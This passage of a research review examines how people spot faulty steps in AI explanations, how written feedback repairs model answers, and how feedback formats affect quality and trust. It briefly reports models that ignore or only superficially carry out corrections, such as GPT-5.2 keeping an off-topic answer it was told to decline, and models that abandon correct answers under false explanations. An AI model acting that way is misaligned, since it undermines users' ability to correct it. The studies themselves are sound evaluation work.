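Both experiments suggest that format affects whether people find the faulty step more than whether they notice an error. The formats differed by 12 points in accuracy and 19 in localization in the first experiment, and by less than five points in detection and 43 in localization in the second. A developer who wants people to point out faulty steps therefore has some reason to show the steps in order, with each calculation where the model uses it. The evidence for adding a panel with the problem and its key numbers is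 weaker, because only the first experiment included one, and it made several other changes at the same time. Neither experiment shows that any format reduces false alarms.

### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error has a known location, which makes people's answers easy to score, but it can also be unusually easy to find. If a researcher changes the departure time in step 1 of the ferry explanation to 8:30 but leaves "9:30 plus 50 minutes" in step 3, a reader can spot the contradiction without looking at the timetable. If the model had misread the timetable, it would probably have used 8:30 throughout, and the explanation would have been consistent.

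The available results fit this concern, although they come from different tasks. Without highlights, students in *HoT* recognized 72% of real wrong answers, while participants in the study by Lim and colleagues flagged more than 90% of planted errors. The time limit in *HoT* and the repeated problems in the other study may each explain part of the difference.

How easily people find errors also depends on the type of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted missing premises, contradictions and invented details in chains of reasoning about images. Both people and models found the missing premises hardest to spot. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, which a reader can see on the page. An omission is also harder to localize, because there may be no single wrong step to name. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps and found no significant difference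 between formats for any of their nine error types. But each comparison had only about 31 judgements per format, so the experiment could have detected only large differences.

Real reasoning can also be much longer than four to seven steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) examined 13 chains of thought that averaged about 156 sentences each. It introduced ReasonDiag, a tool that displays a long chain as an interactive diagram, marks suspect steps in red, and traces which later steps depend on them. In a test, the software caught 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong, so people still had to check them.

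Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag in interviews. One, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step calculation with a wrong final answer. She followed the diagram's red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. This shows how a diagram could help someone search a long explanation, but the interviews did not compare the diagram with plain text. The calculation also contained mistakes that the model later tried to correct. Researchers who use real model reasoning have to decide whether a reader should report a mistake that the model has already fixed.

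### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would change one feature at a time. It could show the same solution as text or as a graph, each with and without step-by-step controls, colour and a summary of the problem. Participants would see each problem only once, so they couldn't compare a flawed explanation with a correct one. The same design could test graphs of arguments, or displays that split a long answer into separate claims.

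The experiment should vary the mix of right and wrong answers. One group could see equal numbers of each, and another could see mostly right answers, as people do when they use a reliable model. Researchers would report error detection, false alarms and localization separately for each group. They would also need to include real errors and omissions alongside planted mistakes, and some explanations as long as those current models produce.

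The problems should be hard enough that participants need the explanation. Zhou and colleagues had undergraduates check maths written for schoolchildren, so many could have solved the problems themselves and compared their answers with the model's. Zhou and colleagues argue that checking a solution is a different task from solving a problem, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. That is reasonable, but a format that helps people check problems they can easily solve may not help with harder ones.

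Finally, the experiment would have to be larger. Lim and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 2 in 26 for plain chain of thought and 5 in 24 for Least-to-Most. If these were the true rates, researchers would need about 110 independent judgements of correct explanations for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lim and colleagues had about 25 for most formats, and Zhou and colleagues had about 31.

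## Whether written feedback repairs the answer

Finding the faulty step helps only if the reader can then get it fixed. Malaviya and colleagues tested whether written feedback on their five rationale formats could get such steps fixed.

### From a comment to a new answer

The experiment used questions that gpt-3.5-turbo had got wrong in all five formats, 98 from Quoref and 111 from PubMedQA. For each question, one participant saw the passage, the correct answer and all five rationales in random order, each with the wrong answer it had produced. The participant commented on every rationale, which gave 490 comments for Quoref and 555 for PubMedQA. Because the same person commented on all five formats for each question, easier questions or more skilled commenters could not explain differences between formats.

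Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and those who commented on PubMedQA worked in healthcare. The instructions asked them to imagine that they were helping a student learn reading comprehension. They first judged whether each rationale contained enough information to answer the question and whether it represented the passage accurately. Then they wrote feedback in four parts:

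1. **Location:** the step or question that contains the error.
2. **Type:** for example, missing information or an incorrect inference.
3. **Description:** what is wrong, with concrete details from the passage.
4. **Suggestion:** an edit that would repair the rationale.

Participants could not state the correct answer, and the researchers excluded comments that gave it away.

The researchers then gave gpt-3.5-turbo the passage, the question, the original rationale and the feedback. They prompted the model to correct the rationale, stay faithful to the passage and include enough information to answer the question. As in the original system, a separate call answered the question using only the revised rationale. They checked by hand whether each revised rationale incorporated the feedback.

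Participants knew the correct answer, so this experiment, unlike the ones on error detection, did not require them to notice the error themselves. A user who only suspects a mistake would probably write less useful comments.

### One question, five comments

One PubMedQA question is whether vitamin D deficiency is related to the development of osteochondritis dissecans. Most of the patients in the medical study had low vitamin D, and the model cited this as evidence that deficiency plays a role. The participant objected that the study had no control group. Low vitamin D might be just as common among people who never develop the disorder.

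The participant made this objection to all five rationales but located and classified the error differently. The descriptions below are shortened and reworded.

| Format | Location | Type of error | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | Step 1 | Missing information | Vitamin D could simply be low in this population |
| Annotated report | Step 3 | Incorrect inference | Low levels among patients don't show that vitamin D plays a role |
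| Procedural plan | Step 1 | Missing information | There is no control group to compare the patients with |
| Subquestions | Question 4 | Missing information | Without a control group, we can't infer a cause |
| Decision tree | "Yes" branch of question 3 | Incorrect inference | The model must have made a wrong inference and taken the wrong branch |

The differences probably reflect what each format shows. Marked-up quotations contain no conclusion to dispute, so the participant could only say that something was missing. The annotated report shows the model's conclusion next to the quotation, so the participant could challenge that conclusion directly. The comment on the decision tree is the vaguest, since the participant assumed there was a wrong inference without saying what it was.

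A good revision would add that the study had no comparison group and so does not settle the question. This point fits easily in a note in an annotated report but is hard to express as a quotation, because abstracts rarely include what a study did not do.

### How many answers became right

| Format | Quoref, edit accuracy | Quoref, repair rate | PubMedQA, edit accuracy | PubMedQA, repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
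| Marked-up quotations | 50.0% | 29.7% | 71.0% | 15.0% |
| Annotated report | 51.7% | 38.3% | 63.0% | 20.4% |
| Procedural plan | 57.9% | 38.6% | 55.8% | 8.7% |
| Subquestions | 49.2% | 36.5% | 59.0% | 14.3% |
| Decision tree | 56.3% | 37.5% | 69.5% | 17.1% |

Most answers stayed wrong after feedback in every format. On Quoref, four formats had repair rates within about two points of each other, and the rate for marked-up quotations was noticeably lower. On PubMedQA, the annotated report had the highest repair rate, more than twice that of the procedural plan. Even that rate was below the one-third expected from guessing at random among yes, no and maybe. This is less surprising given that the researchers had selected questions that the model got wrong five times.

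The procedural plan had the highest repair rate on Quoref and the lowest on PubMedQA. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that its strict operations suit general reading questions, while medical inferences involve nuances that are easier to express in free text. Their examples fit this account. One Quoref question asks for the first name of a person whose son was a bachelor diplomat. In all five formats, the model stopped at the son, Charles, and the participant asked it to look for his parent. A procedural plan can include a search for a person, but none of its four operations is suited to pointing out that a medical study lacks a control group.

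However, the account doesn't explain the whole ranking. On PubMedQA, subquestions and marked-up quotations had nearly the same repair rate, even though only subquestions allow free text.

### Ignored feedback and feedback that doesn't help

A repair can fail because the model doesn't carry out the feedback, or because it does and still gives a wrong answer. Let e be the edit accuracy and r the repair rate. Let a be the share of answers that become right when the revised rationale carries out the feedback, and b the share that become right when it doesn't. Then

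r = ea + (1 − e)b

Malaviya and colleagues report e and r but not a and b. Since b can't be negative, a can be at most r/e. For marked-up quotations on PubMedQA, this limit is 0.150/0.710, or about 21%. So at least 79% of the revised rationales that carried out the feedback still led to a wrong answer. If the model had carried out every comment and the extra edits had worked no better than the ones it did make, the repair rate would have risen from 15% to at most 21%.

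On PubMedQA, most of the edits the model made failed to fix the answer. The upper limit on the share that succeeded ranges from 16% for procedural plans to 32% for annotated reports. On Quoref, the limit is much higher, between 59% and 74% depending on the format. Ignored feedback may have been the larger problem there, since the model failed to carry out between 42% and 51% of the comments.

Some answers that counted as repaired may have relied on invented quotations. When the model revised rationales that contained quotations, it sometimes misquoted the passage, adding information that wasn't there. Feedback that asks for missing information may encourage such additions if the passage doesn't contain that information.

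### The easiest format to comment on

Participants rated marked-up quotations the easiest to comment on, and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that this is because missing information is easy to point out. The participants' other ratings are consistent with this, since they judged marked-up quotations the least likely to contain enough information but, on Quoref, the most accurate, with 58% fully faithful to the passage.

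Marked-up quotations had the lowest repair rate on Quoref. On PubMedQA, they had the highest edit accuracy but only the third-highest repair rate. This may be because another quotation is easy to request and to add, even if it does not settle the question.

The formats rank differently by time spent than by participants' ratings. On average, participants took between six and just over eight minutes per rationale. Marked-up quotations were the quickest format on PubMedQA, at 379 seconds, but on Quoref they took 397 seconds, about as long as decision trees, the slowest format there. Decision trees were also the slowest on PubMedQA, at 494 seconds, and had the second-highest repair rate.

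The researchers paid $15 an hour plus some bonuses. Based on these times, a comment cost roughly $1.50 to $2 before bonuses, and a repaired answer cost roughly $4 (procedural plans on Quoref) to $21 (procedural plans on PubMedQA). The low repair rates affect a developer's budget more than small differences in writing time.

### How reliable the rankings are

Judging by the published percentages, only about 57 to 64 of the 98 Quoref comments per format counted towards the results, compared with about 104 to 108 of 111 on PubMedQA. Most of the excluded comments probably revealed the answer. Quoref answers are often names, and it can be hard to explain who the right person is without naming them. The exclusions may have removed some of the most specific comments. They also mean that the Quoref results for different formats do not cover exactly the same questions.

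On Quoref, feedback repaired 22 of 57 answers with the best format and 19 of 64 with the worst (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.34). On PubMedQA, it repaired 22 of 108 with the best and 9 of 104 with the worst (p = 0.02). The PubMedQA result is stronger evidence of a difference between formats, but five formats allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the result would not pass a strict correction for that many. Fisher's test also ignores that the formats share questions, so a paired test could detect smaller differences.

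Malaviya and colleagues used a paired test that repeatedly resampled the questions to see how stable each difference was, and they counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.1. With ten comparisons per dataset, this threshold would produce an average of about one false positive per dataset if the formats were equally good. Some of the results are also puzzling. They mark a gap of about one percentage point between procedural plans and decision trees on Quoref as significant, and they mark the difference between procedural plans and subquestions as significant in one row of their results but not in another.

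The paper's appendix provides a check with a second sample of questions, which were answered incorrectly in only three of the five formats.

| Format | Quoref repair rate, all five wrong | Quoref repair rate, three wrong | PubMedQA repair rate, all five wrong | PubMedQA repair rate, three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | 29.7% | 63.0% | 15.0% | 33.3% |
| Annotated report | 38.3% | 58.1% | 20.4% | 45.2% |
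| Procedural plan | 38.6% | 58.8% | 8.7% | 33.3% |
| Subquestions | 36.5% | 72.7% | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| Decision tree | 37.5% | 38.1% | 17.1% | 13.6% |

Most repair rates were much higher in this sample, probably because the questions were easier. The model had already answered each of them correctly in two formats. Marked-up quotations rose from last to second in the rankings on Quoref, and procedural plans were no longer last on PubMedQA. Decision trees on PubMedQA had the highest edit accuracy in either sample, at 88.6%, but only 13.6% of the answers became correct.

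This second sample is even smaller, and the percentage for subquestions on Quoref could come from as few as 11 cases. The annotated report's first place on PubMedQA was the only top ranking that held in both samples. That gives developers some reason to prefer quotations with free-text notes when experts comment on medical answers. The evidence does not support choosing one format over another for general reading questions.

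### Revising without feedback

Malaviya and colleagues did not test revision without feedback. Their revision prompt told the model to write a faithful rationale with enough information, and this instruction might have improved some rationales regardless of the feedback. In the second sample, 58.8% of the answers from procedural plans on Quoref became correct, but only 52.9% of the revised plans carried out the feedback, so at least some answers were repaired without the requested edit.

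A right answer after a comment is weak evidence that the comment helped. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with particular misconceptions and received feedback that was targeted, generic or about something else. Stronger models usually produced the right correction in all three cases, apparently because they had solved the problem again.

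*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* includes the missing comparison. The researchers planted errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code and mathematics, then had two models revise the answers with different amounts of simulated user feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

| Feedback given | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
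|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors without any feedback, so counting repairs alone would have greatly exaggerated the value of the comments. Full feedback still eliminated about two-thirds of the remaining failures. The smaller model gained much more, especially from being told how to fix the problem. (The paper's main text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.)

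The researchers also tested feedback from real conversations. With it, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without feedback, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53%, compared with 26%. A language model judged whether each problem was resolved. These figures are less reliable because its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 for real conversations, compared with 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

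Feedback helps more when the model can't work out for itself what is missing. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge, each with a list of requirements. It then measured what share of the requirements failed on the first attempt were met in the best later attempt. The share was 36.5% for fresh attempts without feedback and 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed. With critiques from a language model, it was 36.8% if the critic didn't know the grading criteria and 73.8% if it did.

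Most of the difference in that experiment came from what the critic knew. Participants in the study by Malaviya and colleagues were in the more favourable position because they could see the correct answer. But bare failure messages can be enough in other settings. On programming tasks, they raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, probably because the model could infer why its code had failed.

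In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. A response passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about ten items. After five attempts without feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 20.8% of the problems and GPT-5 passed 29.1%. When told which items they had failed, they passed 98.4% and 79.0%. When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, models fixed most of the failures it mentioned but few of the others. Some of the gain may come from checklist items revealing parts of the answer, since the researchers derived many of the items from reference answers.

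### What newer models do with feedback

The newer studies show how well more recent models follow feedback and whether following it leads to a correct answer. They don't compare explanation formats, so they can't confirm or overturn the rankings found with gpt-3.5-turbo.

The best recent models almost always carry out feedback that is precise and easy to check. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked 19 models to write texts that met rules such as an exact word count. After each draft, software listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, Qwen3.7 Plus in 69.0%, and the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4%. In failed runs, models often reproduced an earlier draft word for word.

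Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether 842 revisions addressed the feedback given, on tasks in coding, instruction following and specialist knowledge. It judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was acting as an adviser on side jobs and was supposed to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI made painting irrelevant, and the model answered. When the feedback said that it should have declined, the model kept its answer and only recommended a different painting job. It made similar changes on every later attempt.

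Even a revision that addresses all the feedback can fail if it breaks something that was right before. Yen and colleagues found this especially often on tasks with many separate requirements. Edit accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures only whether the model made the requested change.

Clear, accurate feedback can also fail to get the model to the right answer. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. As in the experiment with the five formats, the feedback could not reveal the final answer. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet had up to ten attempts at each problem, and most of the improvement came in the first few. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they could have reached by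 using all the good feedback.

The researchers used o4-mini to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The models' confidence in their first answers did not explain the failures, and different models failed on different questions. Discarding answers that a model had already tried helped, but did not eliminate the failures.

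These models date from early 2025 or before, but Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found a similar limit in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds of hints from a model that could see the solution. The researchers also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to use feedback better, rewarding it for eventually reaching the right answer in conversations that gave hints after each failure. After this training, Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro over several rounds on a set of hard mathematics problems. Training on mathematics also improved how the model used feedback in programming and puzzles.

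The content of a comment still matters for stronger models. In *Feedback Friction*, Llama 4 Maverick reached a final AIME score of 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested four models on translating ordinary language into formal logic and reports gains of 9.6 to 26.5 points for specific feedback over a generic request to try again. These results support asking people for a description and a suggestion, as Malaviya and colleagues did, instead of only a mark beside the faulty step.

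Explaining a correction is especially important when the model can see its earlier reasoning. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that had chosen a wrong option received a short note naming the right one. The note corrected 80.2% of the answers when the model did not see its earlier reasoning, but only 23.3% when it did. Adding a correct explanation to the note raised the 23.3% to 71.4%. A system that collects written feedback could therefore ask people to explain their corrections, or hide the earlier reasoning when the model answers again.

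Explanations also make wrong feedback more persuasive. When the model could see its earlier reasoning, it abandoned 1.9% of its correct answers after a wrong note alone and 20.5% after a wrong note with a false explanation. Participants who know the correct answer are unlikely to mislead the model this way. Ordinary users might, because even people who found the faulty step in the experiment by Lim and colleagues often misidentified the error.

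## What people are asked to write back

In the repair experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, people filled in a four-part form that took about six to eight minutes per rationale. Many systems collect much less, often just a yes or no. The format of the reply limits what people can communicate, however well they understand the mistake.

*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) compared four formats for written feedback. People watched short video clips and checked an AI description of each. In one example, the description is "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", but the person is carrying paper towels.

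| Reply form | Example | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "No" | Something is wrong |
| Marking | "bags of books" | Which words are wrong |
| Correcting | "bags of books" becomes "paper towels" | Which words are wrong and what should replace them |
| Free text | "Person carries paper towels up the stairs" | The same, plus anything the description left out |

This description has four parts: a person, an action, an object and a place. The wrong parts could be any of 15 combinations, and "no" is the right reply to all of them, so it doesn't show which parts are wrong. Marking the wrong parts does show this, but it doesn't supply the right words.

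### Quality and time

Each participant used one reply form and had 30 minutes to review up to 100 descriptions, or about 18 seconds per description for those who finished. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were completely wrong. Shahriari and colleagues excluded 13 people with low scores, leaving 136.

For three of the forms, the quality score is the number of parts a person handled correctly, divided by the number of parts in the description. Suppose the description is "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor", but the clothes go on a bed. Someone who marks "the floor", or changes it to "the bed", handles all four parts correctly and scores 1. Someone who misses the error still scores 0.75. With yes/no, the whole description counts as one item, so someone who misses the error scores 0. People who correct or write free text can also earn points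 for accurate additions. Someone who changes "the floor" to "the bed" and adds one more correct detail scores 5/4, or 1.25.

Free text scored significantly higher on average than each of the other forms, partly because its scoring rewards extra detail. Yes/no did not score significantly lower than marking or correcting, even though its scoring is the harshest on oversights. Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge that the scales differ, and they put more weight on changes over time than on absolute scores.

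The main analysis left out the correct descriptions, so a person who always answered "no" would have had a perfect yes/no score. The researchers report that their conclusions held when they included the correct descriptions, but they don't give false alarm rates.

Yes/no replies were the fastest, followed by marking. Correcting and free text took the longest, with no significant difference between them overall.

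### Fatigue in free-text feedback

People replied faster as the session went on, whichever form of feedback they gave. Free text had the highest average quality in each of the first three quarters. In the last quarter, its quality fell sharply, below that of both marking and correcting, and people wrote free text faster than they made corrections.

Fatigue or boredom is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not ask participants how tired they were. Some people may have rushed as the time limit approached. Others may have kept fixing the errors but stopped adding extra details, which would lower their scores.

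Some data also seem to be missing. With 136 people and four quarters, there should be 544 averages to analyse, but the reported statistics imply about 510. Some participants probably ran out of time before the last quarter. If these were mostly slow, careful writers, the scores would have dropped even if nobody's work got worse.

Shahriari and colleagues suggest using free text early on and structured corrections for longer sessions. Their participants were mostly young adults earning extra credit and had no stake in the model, so people who care about the result might keep writing well for longer. A developer could check this by scoring a sample of comments from the start and end of each session.

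### Training models on the replies

In a second experiment, the researchers used the replies to fine-tune (train further) two models that process video and text. The models had to decide whether a description matched a clip. The researchers used 80 clips for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing.

The researchers also tried to get the benefits of free text from shorter replies. Llama 3, a language model, rewrote each description using the person's yes/no answer, marked words or corrections. They then fine-tuned the video models on the rewritten sentences.

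| Reply form | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, original replies | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, original replies | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Marking | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Correcting | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Free text gave the best results of the four original forms. Rewriting helped with corrections, where Llama 3 only had to put the person's words into the sentence. A "no" did not tell the model what was correct, so it often added plausible but wrong details. With Video-LLaVA, this lowered accuracy by 38.9 percentage points.

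Rewritten corrections gave Video-LLaVA its best result, seven points above free text. If a larger test found the same, developers could collect corrections and have software turn them into sentences instead of asking people to write them.

### Whether the models could copy the answer

The prompts in this experiment included the person's reply. In the yes/no version, the model read the description, then read that the user had answered "no" when asked whether it was correct, and was then asked whether the information was accurate. It could answer correctly by copying the user, without using the video. The example prompts for marking and correcting also stated that the user had found the description inaccurate. With free text, the model could compare the description with the user's sentence and answer "no" if they disagreed.

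This would matter most if the test prompts also contained replies. Shahriari and colleagues don't state this outright, but it seems likely, because they define every instance of the task as a video, a description and human feedback, and their evaluation prompt has a slot for the feedback. If so, the accuracies largely reflect how well the models used a reviewer's verdict, not how well they would check videos that nobody had reviewed.

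The losses from rewriting are also harder to interpret. Rewriting a "no" probably removed the explicit verdict from the prompt as well as adding invented details. Reversing every one of Video-LLaVA's answers would have raised its score from 26% to 74%, so the model was not simply guessing. The prompt asked whether "the above information" was accurate, and the model may have judged the rewritten sentence instead of the original description.

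The test was also very small, with only ten clips. Accuracies such as 83.6%, which aren't multiples of 10%, imply more than ten items, probably replies from several people to each clip. But a model that misunderstands one clip may get all of its items wrong, which could change its accuracy by about ten points, and free text beat corrections by only six or seven points.

The two reference points are questionable too. Both models scored 40% without feedback, but a model that always answered "yes" would also score 40% if 40% of the test descriptions were correct. Models trained only on correct descriptions scored 100%, which the researchers treat as the upper limit, but it is unclear how those models could have learned to reject a wrong description.

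In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner test with a much simpler system, a classifier that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Participants reviewed 20 emails. Some gave the correct label for each, and others named three words that pointed to the right sport. The researchers then updated the classifier and tested it on 796 emails that had received no feedback.

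Labels raised a weak classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and words raised it to 86.2%. A stronger classifier improved from 94.4% to 95.1% with labels and to 95.8% with words. Labels alone provided about three-quarters of the gain from the more detailed word replies for the weak classifier, and half for the strong one. The weak classifier had started with only 16 training emails, so 20 more made a large difference.

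Some participants also saw which three words had most influenced each prediction. This explanation changed the average improvement by less than 0.2 points, so people in this task gave equally useful feedback without it.

### Other ways to reduce the effort

Correcting text takes less effort when people type little. *onPanda* (2026) describes a tool for correcting a model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the accepted responses, the model had written 97.0% of the tokens, while people had picked 2.1% from suggestions and typed 0.9%. Three annotators rated the workload at 3.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 for two other annotation tools. One said that ranking responses had required keeping a long context in mind. Because only three people took part and they rated whole tools, the study can't show how much of the difference came from the form of the reply.

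Judging an answer in smaller pieces can be harder than judging it whole. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), annotators judged medical answers either as a whole or sentence by sentence. One annotator preferred judging single sentences because the judgements had more depth, although they took more mental effort. Another found highlighted sentences tricky to judge because they still had to consider the context.

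Choosing the better of two outputs may not save time either. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them from 1 to 5, but they agreed with one another more when comparing.

A comparison also doesn't show why someone chose one output over the other. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, about 17 percentage points above chance. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of that advantage was associated with length, since the better outputs tended to be longer. Scores on separate criteria could reveal more, but about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

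### Whether giving feedback changes trust

Asking users for feedback might also change how they see the system, though early studies reached different conclusions. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even if it improved. The researchers suspected that people remembered errors better after correcting them.

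Smith-Renner and colleagues found that giving feedback raised trust in the weak email classifier and reduced frustration. With the strong classifier, feedback had no clear overall effect, but people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. The researchers told people that the classifier would learn from their feedback after the session. It did not change during the session, so any gain in trust came before people could see an improvement.

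The two studies conflict less on perceived accuracy, which detailed feedback lowered in both. People who named words for the weak classifier trusted it more than people who gave no feedback did, but rated it less accurate.

In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process*, Kim, Koh and colleagues (2020) reported that people who could adjust a film recommender had greater satisfaction and understanding. The study had only 24 participants. Half could move sliders to change how much features such as genre counted, while the other half could only click "like" or "dislike". The recommendations changed in response, so the slider group may simply have been recommended films they liked more.

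The study's main score is also a poor measure of understanding. It multiplies the number of liked recommendations by

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−90x))

where x runs from −90, for complete confidence that every explanation is wrong, to 90, for complete confidence that every one is right. This measures agreement with the explanations more than understanding. Even at x = 1, f is almost exactly 1, and at x = −1 it is almost 0. For anyone who agreed with the explanations on balance, the published formula therefore just counts likes.

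Honeycutt and colleagues returned to the question in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). Their first experiment used the face detector again, with 107 people. Some only judged whether each result was correct, while others also fixed the boxes. Half of each group believed the system was learning from them, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

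The detailed results for this experiment don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. Neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the groups, although the difference in estimated accuracy came close (p = 0.05). People who fixed boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. Two of the four conditions reused data from the 2020 study, so this was not an independent replication.

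The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the subject, and some also changed the list of words that explained the prediction. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that correcting objective errors harms trust, while giving feedback on matters of opinion, such as which words are most relevant, does not. This might explain some of the older disagreements, but the researchers did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment. The text program also differed from the face detector in giving explanations. Trust did not differ significantly in the face experiment, so there is little contrast between the experiments to explain.

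Research on chatbots gives some support to the idea that noticing errors reduces trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied less on an assistant after learning that it had argued for a false answer in four consecutive rounds. Even then, when people were unsure of their own answers, it persuaded them 61% of the time. But participants were told about the errors and did not have to correct them, so the result doesn't show that writing feedback has the same effect.

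None of these studies tested whether commenting on a language model's explanations changes trust in it, and the results are too mixed to predict the direction of any effect. They give developers a reason not to judge accuracy by reviewers' impressions. Accuracy was constant in all three of the 2026 experiments, but people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text program was getting better.

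## What people say they understand and trust

People can misjudge both how accurate a system is and how much an explanation has helped them. In another experiment on their five rationale formats, Malaviya and colleagues asked participants how much the explanations had helped.

### Ratings of the five formats

Forty people rated rationales for correct answers on Quoref, and 44 people working in healthcare did the same on PubMedQA. For each rationale, participants said how much it helped them understand the model's reasoning, from "very beneficial" to "not beneficial at all", and how likely they would be to trust the answer if the rationale came with it.

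Annotated reports, which pair quotations with notes, were among the top formats on both sets of questions, Quoref and PubMedQA. Procedural plans also ranked at the top on Quoref, as did subquestions on PubMedQA.

Participants then scored, from 1 to 5, how much they valued five properties of a rationale: attribution, depth of reasoning, step-by-step order, strictness (well-defined steps with fixed inputs and outputs) and conciseness. Attribution and depth had the highest average scores, and depth mattered most to the PubMedQA group. The form preset every score to 3, which may have made the differences look smaller than they were.

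Malaviya and colleagues conclude that a rationale should quote its source and give enough insight into the reasoning. The format ratings only weakly support the recommendation to quote. Subquestions, which contain no quotations, were among the top two formats on PubMedQA, while marked-up quotations were not in the top two on either dataset, even though they consist entirely of quotations. People may value quotations but not give them much weight when rating a particular explanation.

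People may instead have responded to how complete a rationale was. In the repair experiment, participants judged annotated reports and subquestions the most likely to contain enough information to answer the question. These were also the two most trusted formats on PubMedQA, although the comparison is indirect because the rationales in the repair experiment had led to wrong answers.

The formats could differ greatly, as in one example from the study that asks whether coating an implant with an antibacterial gel reduces bacterial growth in the laboratory. The marked-up version is one quoted sentence. The subquestion version has five questions with full answers. One of the five repeats the original question almost word for word and is answered "yes", although the prompt prohibited this. Readers may well find the longer version more reassuring.

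### What correct answers leave out

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust "warranted" if it results from the system's ability to do what the user is counting on. Users who trust an accurate model because of its polished interface would trust it just as much if it became less accurate, so their trust is unwarranted even while the model's answers are right.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* proposes a test of how much trust is warranted. Researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Malaviya and colleagues took only the first measurement. Their participants also lost nothing if an answer was wrong, whereas *Formalizing Trust* argues that trust involves accepting a risk.

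A simpler check is to mix right and wrong answers and pay people for judging them correctly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

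| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

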